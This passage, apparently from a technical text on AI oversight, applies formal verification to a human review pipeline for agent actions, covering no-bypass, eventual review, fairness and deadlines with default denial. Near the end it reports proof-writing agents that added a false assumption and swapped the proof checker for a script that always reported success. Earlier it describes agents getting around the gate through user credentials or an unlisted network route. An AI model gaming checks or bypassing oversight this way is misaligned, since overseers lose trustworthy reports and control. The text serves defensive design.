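The circularity disappears if the gate compares the action named in each ruling with the one in the slot and ignores rulings that do not match. The gate then needs no assumption about which action a ruling names, and a misdirected denial does no harm. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate of this kind for workflows that end in an irreversible step such as merging code.

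Their design stores each approval with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved item and the version of the governing policy. An adapter checks this record and the path the workflow took just before the step runs. Any later change to the item invalidates the record. If the reviewer edits the item, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

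Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing such records from 271,035 traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows that the records can be built from real work, but they did not try the gate on a running agent.

### A proof of no-loss

No-loss requires every flagged action without a decision to be in the queue or with a reviewer. The difficult moment is the handover between them. Let handed(a) become true when a reviewer takes a, and false again if the reviewer returns it undecided, for instance at the end of a shift. The requirement then splits into one invariant for each module:

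Queue: □(flagged(a) ∧ ¬handed(a) ⇒ queued(a))

Reviewers: □(handed(a) ∧ ¬decided(a) ⇒ taken(a))

Both formulas are true at the start, when there are no flags. A flag puts the action into the queue in the same step. Only a take removes an action from the queue, which makes handed(a) true, and a return puts it back. On the reviewers' side, a take makes handed(a) and taken(a) true together, and an action leaves a reviewer only through a decision or a return. No other step affects either formula. A full queue refuses the flag, so the action stays at the gate unflagged and is not lost.

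Any flagged action without a decision is with a reviewer if handed(a) is true and in the queue if not. Neither module requires any assumption about how the other works inside, but a take or a return must happen at the same moment for both.

That agreement takes some effort when the queue and the review software are separate services. If the queue deletes an entry before sending it, a crash between the two steps loses the action. If the queue instead waits for confirmation before deleting the entry, no action is lost, but a missing confirmation can make it send the same entry to a second reviewer. This fix for no-loss breaks an assumption in the proof of no-bypass. For example, one reviewer could deny the action, the gate could refill the slot with a different command, and the second reviewer's approval would then apply to the new command.

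Changing both records in a single database transaction avoids both failures, because either both changes take effect or neither does. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) similarly assumes, for its own guarantee, that each operation that changes an agent's authority either commits completely or leaves the stored state unchanged. A gate that compares actions would also make the duplicate harmless, since it would reject the outdated approval.

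### Every action must pass the gate

In the model, only the gate can execute an action. A real system must meet this as a separate requirement. Security engineers call it complete mediation, meaning that every access to a protected resource goes through a check. If the agent can execute actions another way, an unapproved action can run even when every module in the table fulfils its contract.

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe such a route around the gate in coding agents like Claude Code and Cursor. These agents restrict access to files and the network, but they typically run terminal commands with the user's credentials within reach, so an agent could use those credentials directly. *Guarded Commits* therefore assumes that only the adapter holds the credential for the irreversible step, and whoever deploys the system must ensure this.

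*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) expresses complete mediation as a condition on a graph. The graph has an arrow wherever the agent can reach a tool or a tool can reach a protected effect. Mediation is complete if removing the gate cuts every path from the agent to the protected effects.

The evidence for this applies to one version of an inventory of routes, so a new tool requires new evidence. It covers only the routes listed, because reading source code cannot reveal every effect a machine might have. An inventory that listed a package server only as a source of downloads would have missed the route by which OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026. Tools can search a workflow for paths around a human gate, but they can find only paths that the workflow's description covers.

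Isolation reduces the dependence on such a list. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, run the agent inside a sandbox called the Airlock, whose tools are the agent's only channel to the world. The agent must supply a proof that each call respects the agreed constraints, and the Airlock checks the proof before running the call. In their travel example, the Airlock keeps the client's passport file. The agent can ask the Airlock to send the file to the consulate but never has the file itself, so it cannot send the passport by another route. The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, as long as the isolation holds.

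### Other ways the proof can fail

The proof relies on the gate marking a slot in one step and acting on the mark in a later one. If a faster gate ran the action in the same step as the approval, a wrong ruling would violate R and G at the same time. A verifier who had checked only that each guarantee lasts as long as the other would find no fault with either module, because neither failed first. Only one module needs the stronger contract, though. If the rulings in state n + 1 are correct whenever G has held through state n, the faster gate is safe as long as it acts correctly on correct rulings.

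*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* gives a small example of the same problem with money. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the system. Either purchase alone is within the budget, but if both agents buy at once, they spend $105,000.

Abadi and Lamport met this difficulty when they connected two queues in series to make a larger one. The specification of the larger queue did not allow one item to enter and another to leave in the same step, but the two smaller specifications together did. So they had to add the assumption that different components never change their outputs at the same time.

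An assumption that no module guarantees is easy to overlook. Suppose the detector's supplier never promised that it would flag an action only once. The queue still passes its own check, which assumes single flags, and the reviewers and the gate pass theirs. Yet two reviewers may receive the same action. Checking hypothesis (1) of the Composition Theorem reveals the gap, because the queue's assumption does not follow from any guarantee, but only if someone has written the assumption down. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) writes down assumptions about the environment for agents that call tools, in contracts that keep them separate from the agent's guarantees.

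Other assumptions concern things that no module can guarantee. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a gate, written in Lean and proved to admit a tool call only if the policy allows it. The gate checks each call against evidence that it takes as given, such as the current state of a customer's order, so someone has to ensure that the evidence is correct. Ciliberto and colleagues make a party responsible for each remaining assumption, which tells the operator whom to ask about it but does not make it true.

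An update can also invalidate a previously correct proof. For example, a new version of the detector might resend a flag if the queue does not respond within a second. It detects as well as before and would pass any accuracy test, but it no longer meets its contract, and a slow queue now leads to duplicate reviews. A replacement is safe if it assumes no more than the old module and guarantees no less, so the operator has to check the new version against the contract as well as test its performance.

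Some of the new designs at least detect changes. *Guarded Commits* fixes the policy version at the start of each transaction and rejects an approval given under a different version. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, both parties verify which build of the Airlock is running before they sign.

### Two composition results for AI agents

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the software around a model should enforce safety. The paper represents each preventive mechanism, such as a permission gate or an output filter, as a finite-state monitor. It states that if no two monitors observe the same events and each enforces a safety property, then together they enforce all of those properties.

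The result also covers checks that accept a task as finished only if there is hard evidence, such as a test run, if the checks are independent of one another. Ng and colleagues prove it using standard results on parallel composition. For monitors that share events, they use assume-guarantee reasoning instead. Verification takes polynomial time when monitors have disjoint events or run in sequence, and exponential time in general. They consider the general case manageable because deployed monitors tend to be small.

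The disjoint case does not cover the example pipeline. The detector and the queue share the flag event, the queue and the reviewers share the take event, and no-bypass relates the gate's executions to the reviewers' approvals. A single monitor could enforce no-bypass by observing both executions and approvals, but the disjoint case would then apply only if no other monitor observed either event.

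But the condition is stricter than safety requires for monitors that only block events. Adding such a monitor can only remove traces, so any φᵢ that held before still holds. Sharing becomes a problem when monitors do more than block. For example, one might roll back a file that another has just checked. Ng and colleagues recommend safeguards that include automatic rollback, so this could happen in the systems they have in mind.

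*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* includes a human decision queue in its proofs. If an agent proposes a change that would violate an invariant, the supervising program either rejects the change or, if that invariant calls for human judgement, puts it into the queue. The program accepts no other proposal while the queue contains an item, so the queue never contains more than one.

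The human may commit any well-formed state, even one that violates an invariant, so the theorem shows only that the invariants hold in every reachable state if they hold at the start and every human commit preserves them. In contract terms, the human's good judgement is an assumption that no module guarantees. Another theorem shows that every human decision adds exactly one log entry, which points to the escalation the decision resolves, and that no escalation gets two decisions. When a human commits a state, the entry also records whether the state satisfies each invariant, so an auditor can find every commit that broke one.

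Stopping all activity while a person decides ensures that nothing changes, but it is drastic. If the agents produced twelve escalations per hour of work and each decision took five minutes, they would be stopped half the time. The example pipeline freezes only the action under review, which is enough to satisfy no-bypass.

Pausing only the action under review is not enough when an invariant involves several actions. A reviewer might approve the $60,000 purchase after seeing an untouched budget, while the detector clears the $45,000 one, and together they would exceed the budget. Stopping everything prevents this, and so would checking the budget again just before each purchase. The paper describes the pause more loosely for one of its two applications, the disclosure of security vulnerabilities, where work stops on a vulnerability report when an expert has to decide about it. If work on other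 reports continues, the system no longer meets the proof's assumption that everything stops.

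## Proving that every flagged action is eventually reviewed

In the proof of no-bypass, the gate and the reviewers relied on each other. Such mutual reliance can produce a false proof of eventual review. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) shows this with two processes and two variables, x and y, which both start at 0. One process waits until y = 1 and then sets x to 1. The other waits until x = 1 and then sets y to 1. Each process has a correct contract: the variable it sets eventually equals 1 if the other variable eventually does. When the two run together, each waits forever for the other, so both variables stay at 0.

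An oversight pipeline can stall in the same way. Suppose the log also stores evidence about each flagged action, such as the agent's earlier commands. Because this evidence is sensitive, the log releases it only after a reviewer has opened the case. To avoid working on incomplete cases, the reviewers open a case only after its evidence has arrived. As a result, no case is ever opened and no flagged action is reviewed. The log and the reviewers still fulfil their contracts, because the log only has to release evidence for cases that someone opens, and the reviewers only have to open cases whose evidence arrives.

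The induction that proved no-bypass fails here at its last step, which extends the result from every finite beginning of a trace to the whole trace. When the log and the reviewers wait forever, both guarantees hold for every finite beginning, because a release and an opening could still follow, but the whole trace violates both.

### A delay in every circle

Banning mutual reliance would rule out real systems that contain it. Rushby's example is the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for networks of control computers. The computers can synchronize their clocks only if they agree on which of them belong to the group, and they can agree on that only if their clocks are synchronized. This is no longer circular when the description includes time, because synchronization in round t depends on agreement in round t − 1, which depends on synchronization in round t − 2, and so on back to the start.

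McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) gives a proof rule that uses such delays. The rule applies to properties of the form □p, where p may contain ◇. Eventual review has this form, with p = flagged(a) ⇒ ◇decided(a). At any moment t of an infinite trace, p is either true or false, even though no finite log can show that it is false. The proof can therefore use induction over the moments of the trace, whereas the safety proof used induction over the lengths of its finite beginnings.

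To use the rule, the verifier draws a graph with a node for each property and an arrow from q to p wherever the proof of p relies on q. An ordinary arrow lets the proof of p at moment t use q at every moment up to and including t. A delayed arrow lets it use q only up to t − 1. Every cycle in the graph must contain at least one delayed arrow, and every property on a cycle must have the form □p. The verifier then has to prove, for each such property:

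Γ ⇒ ¬(Δ U (Θ ∧ ¬p))

Γ stands for the properties outside the cycle that the proof uses. Δ stands for all the properties on the cycle with an arrow to p, and Θ stands for those whose arrow has no delay. q U r, read "q until r", means that r is true at some moment and q is true at every moment before it. So the full formula rules out any moment at which p is false, Θ is true, and Δ has been true at every earlier moment.

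Suppose all these formulas hold and some property on a cycle still fails. Let t be the first moment at which any of the properties is false. Several may be false at t, but the ordinary arrows alone form no cycle, so some false property p has no ordinary arrow from another false property. Everything in Θ is then true at t, and everything in Δ was true before t. By the formula for p, p is true at t, which is a contradiction.

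Rushby verified the two-module version of this argument with PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The finished proof is a short induction over time. The first attempt was long and difficult, and other groups had apparently spent months on similar work without success.

Applying the rule to the log and the reviewers exposes the stall. Let p be flagged(a) ⇒ ◇opened(a) and let q be flagged(a) ⇒ ◇released(a). Each relies on the other, so one of the two arrows needs a delay, say the one from p to q. The proof that q is true at moment t can then use p only at earlier moments. If a is flagged at t, p was true before t only because a had not yet been flagged, which doesn't help prove q. A model checker would reject the proof and show a trace in which the log never releases the evidence. Delaying the other arrow leads to the same failure on the reviewers' side.

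The rule works if the dependence goes back in time. McMillan's example is a processor that runs instructions out of order using Tomasulo's algorithm. An instruction waits in a "reservation station" until its operands arrive, and these may be results from another execution unit. At other times, that second unit waits for results from the first. To prove that operands always arrive, the verifier has to assume that earlier instructions produce results, and to prove that instructions produce results, it has to assume that their operands arrive.

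An instruction that produces an operand always enters the machine at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it. McMillan therefore put a delay on the arrow from results to operands, and the other arrow needed none. This left the model checker with five problems of at most 20 state variables each, which it solved in 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The result holds for any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units, provided that the processor's arbiters, which settle competing requests, are fair.

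A safety review team and a security review team could rely on each other in the same way, with each sometimes needing the other's ruling on an earlier case from the same session. The proof works if a case can wait only for cases flagged earlier, because this guarantees the delay the proof needs. Otherwise, two cases could wait for each other forever.

### The same mistake in chip design

Commercial tools for checking chip designs can produce the same false proof. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* (2015), describe a case that they simplified from a real system. It uses AXI4, a standard interface through which one component, the master, sends read and write requests to another, the slave. The engineers wanted two properties:

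- Once the slave offers a write response, the master eventually accepts it.
- Once the master has accepted the first part of a two-part read response, the slave eventually sends the last part.

Each component kept read and write responses in one two-place queue and handled them strictly in order. The deadlock occurred when the master would not accept a write response until it had the last part of an earlier read response, which the slave had queued behind that same write response. Each component passed its check under the assumption that the other's property held, but checking the two together revealed the deadlock.

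Agarwal and colleagues then tried McMillan's rule on the same design. Every way of applying it included a check that failed, so the rule would not have led an engineer to a false proof. But the rule is laborious, because someone has to order the properties and maintain that order as the design changes. Engineers often use the simpler method, in which they assume all the neighbour's properties and check their own, but it is unsound for liveness.

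They also replaced "eventually" with fixed numbers of clock cycles, which made both properties safety properties. With the master's limit set to 8 cycles, the slave failed its check if its limit was 11 or less, and the master failed if the slave's limit was 10 or more. At least one component therefore failed whatever the slave's limit was, and they report similar results for other limits on the master. Using deadlines thus revealed the deadlock even with the simpler method.

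In 2009, a new version of SystemVerilog, the language these checks are written in, changed the meaning of a common way to write "b eventually follows a". Properties written that way became true of every design, and the tools typically gave no warning. An operator can guard against this by removing the reviewers from the model and confirming that the checker then reports a flagged action that is never reviewed.

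The second lesson came from a queue with eight places. The receiving module had a bug that made it report removing an item when the queue was empty. The item counter then wrapped around from 0 to 15, which violated an assumption about the sender one step later. Some tools discard traces that cannot continue without violating an assumption, so they would discard every trace that showed the bug and report the module as proved.

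### Progress and fairness

If a pipeline has no circular waiting, the verifier can use a simpler proof in which each step relies only on earlier results. The proof still needs assumptions, because the models so far permit traces in which everything stops. The weakest useful assumption is progress, which *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) formulates as the requirement that a system that can take a step without help from its environment eventually takes one. According to *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018), no interesting liveness property holds without this assumption, and people often make it implicitly.

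Progress is not enough for eventual review, because the agent could go on proposing actions and the detector could go on clearing them while the reviewers did nothing. The verifier also needs fairness assumptions about particular steps. For a step A, the two usual ones are

Weak fairness: ◇□(A is possible) ⇒ □◇(A happens)

Strong fairness: □◇(A is possible) ⇒ □◇(A happens)

Weak fairness requires a step to happen eventually if it stays possible from some moment on. Strong fairness requires this even if the step keeps becoming impossible, provided it always becomes possible again. If a reviewer is always on duty, taking a case stays possible until someone does it, so weak fairness is enough. If nobody works at night, taking a case becomes impossible every evening, and weak fairness would permit a trace in which nobody ever takes one. The proof then needs strong fairness.

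Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, write the "leads to" form □(P ⇒ ◇Q) as P ↝ Q. If P ↝ Q and Q ↝ R, then P ↝ R, so a verifier can prove a long chain one link at a time. Lamport's rule WF1 proves a single link from weak fairness of a step A. It requires three checks:

1. Every step from a state where P is true leads to a state where P or Q is true.
2. If the step is A, it leads to a state where Q is true.
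3. A is possible in every state where P is true.

If A never happened and Q never became true, P would stay true by the first check. A would then stay possible by the third check, so weak fairness would force A to happen, and Q would become true by the second check. Each check covers a single step, so nobody has to search for infinite traces.

### From flag to decision

In the example pipeline, a flagged action passes from the queue to a reviewer and then to a decision. We assume for now that reviewers never return a case, that cases leave the queue in the order they arrive, and that a reviewer is always on duty.

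The first link, from flagged to queued, needs no fairness assumption because the detector and the queue flag and store the action in one joint step. Since flagged(a) stays true after the action leaves the queue, the proof relies on no-loss, the property that every flagged action is in the queue, with a reviewer, or already decided. The remaining links must show that an action in the queue or with a reviewer is eventually decided.

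We must prove the last link, from taken to decided, before the middle one. It involves only the reviewers. Suppose the review software asks a fixed list of questions, ending with whether to approve or deny the action. Let r be the number of questions left. As long as a reviewer has the action, they can answer the next question, and no other module changes r. By WF1 and weak fairness of answering, r eventually falls by one. It cannot fall forever, so the reviewer eventually decides.

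For the middle link, from queued to taken, let *n* be the number of cases ahead of *a*. New flags join the queue behind *a*, so *n* never rises. If all reviewers are busy, the link already proved shows that one eventually finishes. A free reviewer stays free until taking a case, so a take stays possible until one happens, and weak fairness ensures that one does. Each take either lowers *n* by one or, if *n* is 0, assigns *a* to a reviewer. If 12 cases are ahead of *a*, the 13th take assigns *a*.

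| Link | Module | Fairness assumption | What decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged to queued | Detector and queue, in a joint step | None | Nothing; one step is enough |
| Queued to taken | Queue, relying on the reviewers | Weak fairness of taking a case | Cases ahead of a |
| Taken to decided | Reviewers | Weak fairness of answering the next question | Questions left |

The first link is harder to prove if the detector and the queue are separate services on an unreliable network. The detector has to resend a flag until the queue confirms it, and the proof needs strong fairness of delivery, because delivery is possible only while the network is up. The queue also has to ignore duplicate flags.

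*TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for proving that concurrent programs terminate, has a similar rule for loops that may wait for another process. A chosen quantity must not rise in a round that starts while the loop is blocked, and must fall in one that starts while it is unblocked. The verifier must also show that the loop is always eventually unblocked. For the queue, "blocked" means that all reviewers are busy, and the last link shows that a reviewer always eventually becomes free.

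The proof assumes no limit on how fast flags arrive. If they arrive faster than the reviewers can decide them and the queue has unlimited room, every case is still eventually reviewed, but the waits grow without limit. The eventual-review property covers only flagged actions, so an action that a full queue leaves unflagged at the gate could wait forever without violating it. To cover these actions, an operator has to require that every proposed action is eventually cleared or decided. The proof then needs strong fairness for each waiting action, because other actions may take every place that opens in the queue.

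### Where the chain breaks

Under priority service, a queued case is no longer guaranteed to be taken. Suppose high-severity flags go ahead of low-severity ones, and action a has low severity. The number of cases ahead of a can then rise as well as fall. If at least one high-severity case is always waiting, reviewers keep taking cases but never reach a, which is starvation. Weak fairness of the take step holds in this trace because takes keep happening. Even strong fairness for taking a would not rule out the trace, because a is never first in the queue and so taking it is never possible.

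One repair is to let at most 20 later flags overtake any case. The proof can then use the sum of the number of cases ahead of a and the number of overtakings still allowed. An overtaking adds one to the first number and subtracts one from the second, so the sum stays the same, and every take lowers it. Low-severity cases may still wait a long time, but they no longer wait forever.

If reviewers can return cases without limit, a case that has been taken may never be decided. A reviewer who finds the evidence too thin may send the case to the back of the queue and ask for more. If every later reviewer does the same, the case circulates forever, even though everyone keeps working. The agent may cause this, since it can propose any action in the pipeline's model, including actions that are hard to document.

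Strong fairness of deciding would exclude such a trace, because a decision becomes possible every time someone takes the case. But the operator would then be assuming what they want to prove. *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) makes a similar objection with the example of Alice, who chooses between two breakfasts every day. Under both weak and strong fairness, she must eventually have each one, even if she always picks the jam because she is a vegetarian. A reviewer may have an equally good reason to keep asking for evidence. *Justness* (2019) goes further and calls fairness assumptions unwarranted by default.

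A limit on returns is a better solution. Suppose a case can go back at most three times before the reviewer has to approve or deny it. The verifier can then track a pair of numbers, the returns left and the cases ahead, and compare the returns first. A return might change the pair from (3, 0) to (2, 40), which counts as a decrease even though the second number rises, and such pairs cannot decrease forever. Returns at the end of a shift have to count towards the limit too, since otherwise a case could be returned every evening without a decision.

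The chain also breaks if a reviewer takes a case and never finishes it. No-loss still holds because the case is with a reviewer, and the other reviewers keep working normally. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) uses the term "blocking" for an action that needs the environment to take part. Fairness should never force such an action, because the environment may not cooperate. The last link therefore has no proof if the model treats a person's decision as blocking. It can be proved if the decision is an ordinary step of the reviewers module, but the fairness assumption is then a claim about the staff that no tool can check.

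Software can reduce what the proof must assume about reviewers. For example, it could withdraw a case after an hour and offer it to someone else. Fairness is a reasonable assumption for this step because only software takes it. The proof then needs only one reviewer who receives the case to decide it in time. The software has to withdraw the case and reassign it in a single step, because the no-bypass proof relies on only one reviewer having the case at a time. If no reviewer ever decides, the operator can only set a deadline and deny the action by default.

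### What the rules cannot prove

A proof rule is sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if it can prove every true one. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000) showed that two sound rules, McMillan's and Abadi and Lamport's, are incomplete. The true statements such rules cannot prove are typically liveness properties. The counterexamples are simple enough that real systems probably contain similar ones.

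Their counterexample to Abadi and Lamport's rule resembles the queue and the reviewers. One process repeatedly copies y into x. The other repeatedly makes y true and never makes it false while x is false. Together they make x true infinitely often. To prove this, the verifier must assume, when checking the first process, that y is true infinitely often. But the rule derives assumptions only from the safety parts of the guarantees, which here permit everything. The first process then fails its check, because y might always be false. If x stands for "a take happens" and y for "a reviewer is free", the rule cannot prove that takes keep happening.

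McMillan's rule allows liveness assumptions, but it does not allow helper statements outside the goal. Namjoshi and Trefler show this limitation with two processes that juggle four tokens. Each process has a left and a right hand, and each hand holds one token. At every step each token moves to the next hand, so all four hands are always full. The rule cannot prove that the left hands are always full, because their tokens come from the right hands, which the goal does not mention. The proof works if the verifier adds to the goal that the right hands are always full.

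Their own rule adds such statements. Suppose module M₁ is responsible for g₁, module M₂ for g₂, and the goal is □(g₁ ∧ g₂). Say that q constrains p if p is true at every moment before which q has always been true. The verifier chooses two helper statements, h₁ and h₂, and proves:

M₁: (h₂ ∧ g₂) constrains ((h₂ ⇒ g₁) ∧ h₁)

M₂: (h₁ ∧ g₁) constrains ((h₁ ⇒ g₂) ∧ h₂)

The rule is sound and complete. In the example with x and y, h₂ can be "y is true infinitely often" and h₁ can be "true". The helpers need to mention only the variables that the two modules share, provided that any assumption about the outside world also mentions only those variables. In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010), Namjoshi and Trefler extend the rule to any number of modules. They also show how to turn every proof by this rule into a chain and vice versa, so circular reasoning is convenient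 but not necessary.

*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) seems to contradict this result. Maier considers rules in which each module satisfies its property if the other's property holds. Such a rule needs an extra condition to exclude unsound circular reasoning, and Maier calls the rule compositional only if the verifier can check that condition for each module separately. Maier calls the rule complete if the condition holds whenever the modules pass their checks and the conclusion is true.

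An invented example shows why no rule can have all these qualities. Suppose an emergency override happens only if the gate and the detector both permit it at the same step. The gate permits it only at step i and the detector only at step j. The goal is that the override never happens. Each module satisfies this goal if it may assume the goal, so both circular checks always succeed. But the conclusion is true only if i and j differ. The extra condition would have to check this using a fixed number of yes-or-no facts about each module. Because there are infinitely many possible steps, some two gates with different steps must have the same yes-or-no facts. Pair each of these gates with a detector that uses the first gate's step. The condition gives the same result for both pairs, although the first pair is unsafe and the second is safe.

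The results are consistent because they define "complete" differently. Maier takes the properties as given and asks whether a local test can recognize every harmless circular argument. Namjoshi and Trefler let the verifier invent helper statements and require only that suitable ones exist. In the override example, "the gate never permits an override except at step i" would be such a statement. Maier shows that any sound and compositional circular rule that is complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense must use helpers. The modules become easier to check, but someone has to find the right helpers, and in the worst case a helper describes everything a module can do at its interface.

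Completeness also depends on which traces the assumptions may describe. Chaki and Gurfinkel, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning for Omega-Regular Systems and Specifications* (2010), found that a chain rule is incomplete if assumptions may describe only infinite traces, but complete if they may also describe finite ones. For example, suppose a detector flags finitely many actions and clears every later one. An assumption that mentions only flags would have to describe a finite sequence, which it cannot do if only infinite traces are allowed.

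### Finding the proof

Liveness proofs for real systems were rare until recently. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of verified consensus protocols, found far fewer proofs of liveness than of safety and described liveness proofs as much harder to mechanize. *Anvil* (2024) proved a liveness property for three controllers in Kubernetes, which runs software on clusters of machines. A controller repeatedly compares the cluster's state with the desired state and corrects any difference, so its main requirement is that the two eventually match and stay matched.

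AI models now write such proofs, including the helper statements. Strelbytska and colleagues gave eleven models 40 tasks each, in two encodings. On one encoding, the models together succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at liveness tasks and in 73 to 76 for each of the three other types. The two strongest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, solved every task. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses harder specifications of real systems. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties, including all 15 safety and liveness properties of a protocol that keeps processors' cached data consistent. Most failed attempts lacked an invariant strong enough to establish the goal, or a step connecting the proved lemmas to it.

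An operator who uses an AI agent to write this proof has to prevent it from changing the model of the pipeline. Cheng and colleagues caught one agent adding a false assumption, from which any theorem follows, and another replacing the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Their software therefore keeps the specification read-only and checks the final proof in a fresh environment. When proving eventual review, an agent could cheat more subtly by adding a fairness assumption about the reviewers, which looks reasonable but supplies the hardest step of the proof. Strelbytska and colleagues note that it is still hard to decide which added assumptions are acceptable.

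### What "depends on the whole system" means

The proof of eventual review never examined the combined states of all the modules, although liveness is commonly said to depend on the whole system. The reviewers' check concerned their own steps, and the queue's check used one guarantee from the reviewers, that they eventually decide every case they have. For the whole pipeline, the verifier has to examine which modules guarantee progress and which other modules' progress each guarantee relies on. For five modules, these dependencies form a small graph, which a verifier can draw from the contracts without knowing how any module works inside.

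Safety contracts also need to be checked together. They may depend on each other, as those of the gate and the reviewers do. Progress guarantees may do so only if every circle of dependencies contains a real delay, as in McMillan's processor.

In *A flexible specification approach for verifying total correctness of fine-grained concurrent modules*, Fasse and Jacobs (2023) describe the established way to keep track of this in concurrent programs, which is to attach obligations to processes. A process that acquires a lock, for example, takes on an obligation to release it. They extend the method to cases in which a different process releases the lock, much as a reviewer might pass a case to a colleague. *TaDA Live* assigns each obligation to a numbered layer, and a process may wait only for obligations in a lower layer than any it holds.

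In the example pipeline, the reviewers' obligation to decide could be in layer 1 and the queue's obligation to hand over cases in layer 2. If the log waits for the reviewers to open a case while the reviewers wait for evidence from the log, their obligations cannot be assigned layers, because each would need a lower number than the other. If the log instead releases the evidence as soon as the detector flags the action, it no longer waits for the reviewers, and layers are possible again.

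An update can also create a circle. Suppose the log sends evidence only after a reviewer opens the case, and reviewers can open cases without evidence. A new version of the review software then hides each case until its evidence arrives, so the log and the software wait for each other. The log has not changed, and the new software still passes its own check if the verifier assumes that evidence always arrives. The operator therefore has to check the graph again whenever a module starts to wait for something new.

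## Replacing eventual review with a deadline and a safe default

The proof of eventual review needs an assumption about people, namely that a reviewer who has a case eventually decides it, and no tool can check that. Timely resolution does not need this assumption, because the pipeline itself denies any flagged action that no reviewer has decided within the time limit T. Let resolved(a) become true when a reviewer decides a or the pipeline denies it automatically. The requirement is then

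□(flagged(a) ⇒ ◇≤T resolved(a))

where ◇≤T means "now or within the next T minutes".

### Why a time limit makes it a safety property

Suppose T is 60 minutes and the detector flags an action at 14:00. If the log shows neither a decision nor a denial by 15:01, the pipeline has violated the requirement, and no later event can undo the violation. Henzinger (1992) explains in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that this differs from eventual review because time keeps moving. Although eventual response is a classical liveness property, response within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety property.

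The explanation assumes that time in the model advances without bound. A trace has infinitely many states, but they can all fall within a finite period. For example, the agent could propose new actions at 14:30, 14:45, 14:52:30 and so on, halving the interval each time, so that the clock never reaches 15:00. If nobody resolves the flagged action, this trace violates the requirement, yet every finite beginning of it could still be continued in a way that meets the deadline. Timely resolution would then not be a safety property under the strict definition.

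Henzinger defines safety relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. If we consider only traces in which time grows without limit, every violation of timely resolution shows up in a finite log. Ouaknine and Worrell build this condition into their definition of a timed trace in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*. They prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a timed automaton (a finite-state machine with clocks) satisfies any given property in a class that includes time-bounded response.

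A verifier can also look for violations by searching the reachable states. *Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications* (2010) describes a tool that runs a clock while a response is outstanding and searches for a state where the clock has passed the time limit. The search found a violation in one of the paper's examples, a medical system with infinitely many reachable states, on which ordinary model checking would never finish. On a system like this, the search may run forever if there is no violation.

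A verifier that ignores traces in which time stops can miss mistakes in the model. Suppose the modeller writes the reviewers' time limit as a rule that the clock cannot pass 30 minutes on a case without a decision. If the model has a state in which no reviewer can decide, time stops there. The verifier then ignores the trace, and the requirement appears to hold. So the verifier also has to check that time can always continue.

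In the real pipeline, a timer may not count all the time that passes. If someone suspends a virtual machine for an hour, its timers may resume an hour late. A restart erases timers that exist only in memory, and an administrator can set a clock back. The pipeline should therefore store each deadline with the action and read a clock that nobody can turn back.

### Adding up the stages

With time limits, the links in the chain from flag to decision become sums. University of Kaiserslautern's *Bounded Response*, an entry on this pattern of requirement, gives the rule:

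□(p ⇒ ◇≤s q) ∧ □(q ⇒ ◇≤t r) ⇒ □(p ⇒ ◇≤(s+t) r)

If q always follows p within s minutes and r always follows q within t minutes, then r always follows p within s + t minutes. For the example pipeline, the operator might set these limits:

| Module | Stage | Limit in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | From proposal to clearance or flag | 2 |
| Queue | From flag to take | 25 |
| Reviewers | From take to decision | 30 |
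| Gate | From decision to enforcement | 1 |

The total is 58 minutes, which leaves two minutes to spare if T is 60. That total runs from the proposal, but the period for timely resolution runs from the flag, so only 56 minutes count toward the requirement.

The sum is correct only if every module stays within its limit, and the queue's 25-minute limit is not guaranteed. If all reviewers have just started cases that take 30 minutes each, the next flagged action waits 30 minutes even if it is first in line. Waits get longer when several detectors share the same reviewers. The sum also leaves out returned cases. If a reviewer can send a case back three times, the case may go through the queue and review four times, which raises the total to 223 minutes.

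The pipeline therefore needs a timer that denies the action when people take too long, and the timer should be in the gate. A timer in the queue would stop covering an action once a reviewer took it, and a timer in the review software would never start if no reviewer took the action. The gate holds the action from its proposal until it is allowed or denied, and it can deny the action without a message from any other module.

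The gate does not take part in the flag event, so its timer starts when an action is proposed. If the timer runs out after 59 minutes and the gate needs at most one more minute to act, every action is resolved within 60 minutes of its proposal, and therefore within 60 minutes of any flag. If all modules meet their time limits, the decision reaches the gate by minute 57, so the timer never cuts off a review that is on time. The timer must not restart when a reviewer returns a case. Unlike eventual review, the timer also covers actions left at the gate without a verdict because a detector is stuck or a queue is full.

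This makes the proof much shorter than the one for eventual review. The gate's contract guarantees that it resolves every action within 60 minutes, whatever the detector, the queue and the reviewers do, so timely resolution follows from that contract alone. The proof no longer assumes reviewer fairness. It does need a stronger assumption about the gate, which must act within a minute of the timer running out, but engineers can test that assumption.

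### What happens when the timer runs out

With default denial, a flagged action that nobody decides in time goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the action. The gate puts it into a slot and stores the deadline with it.
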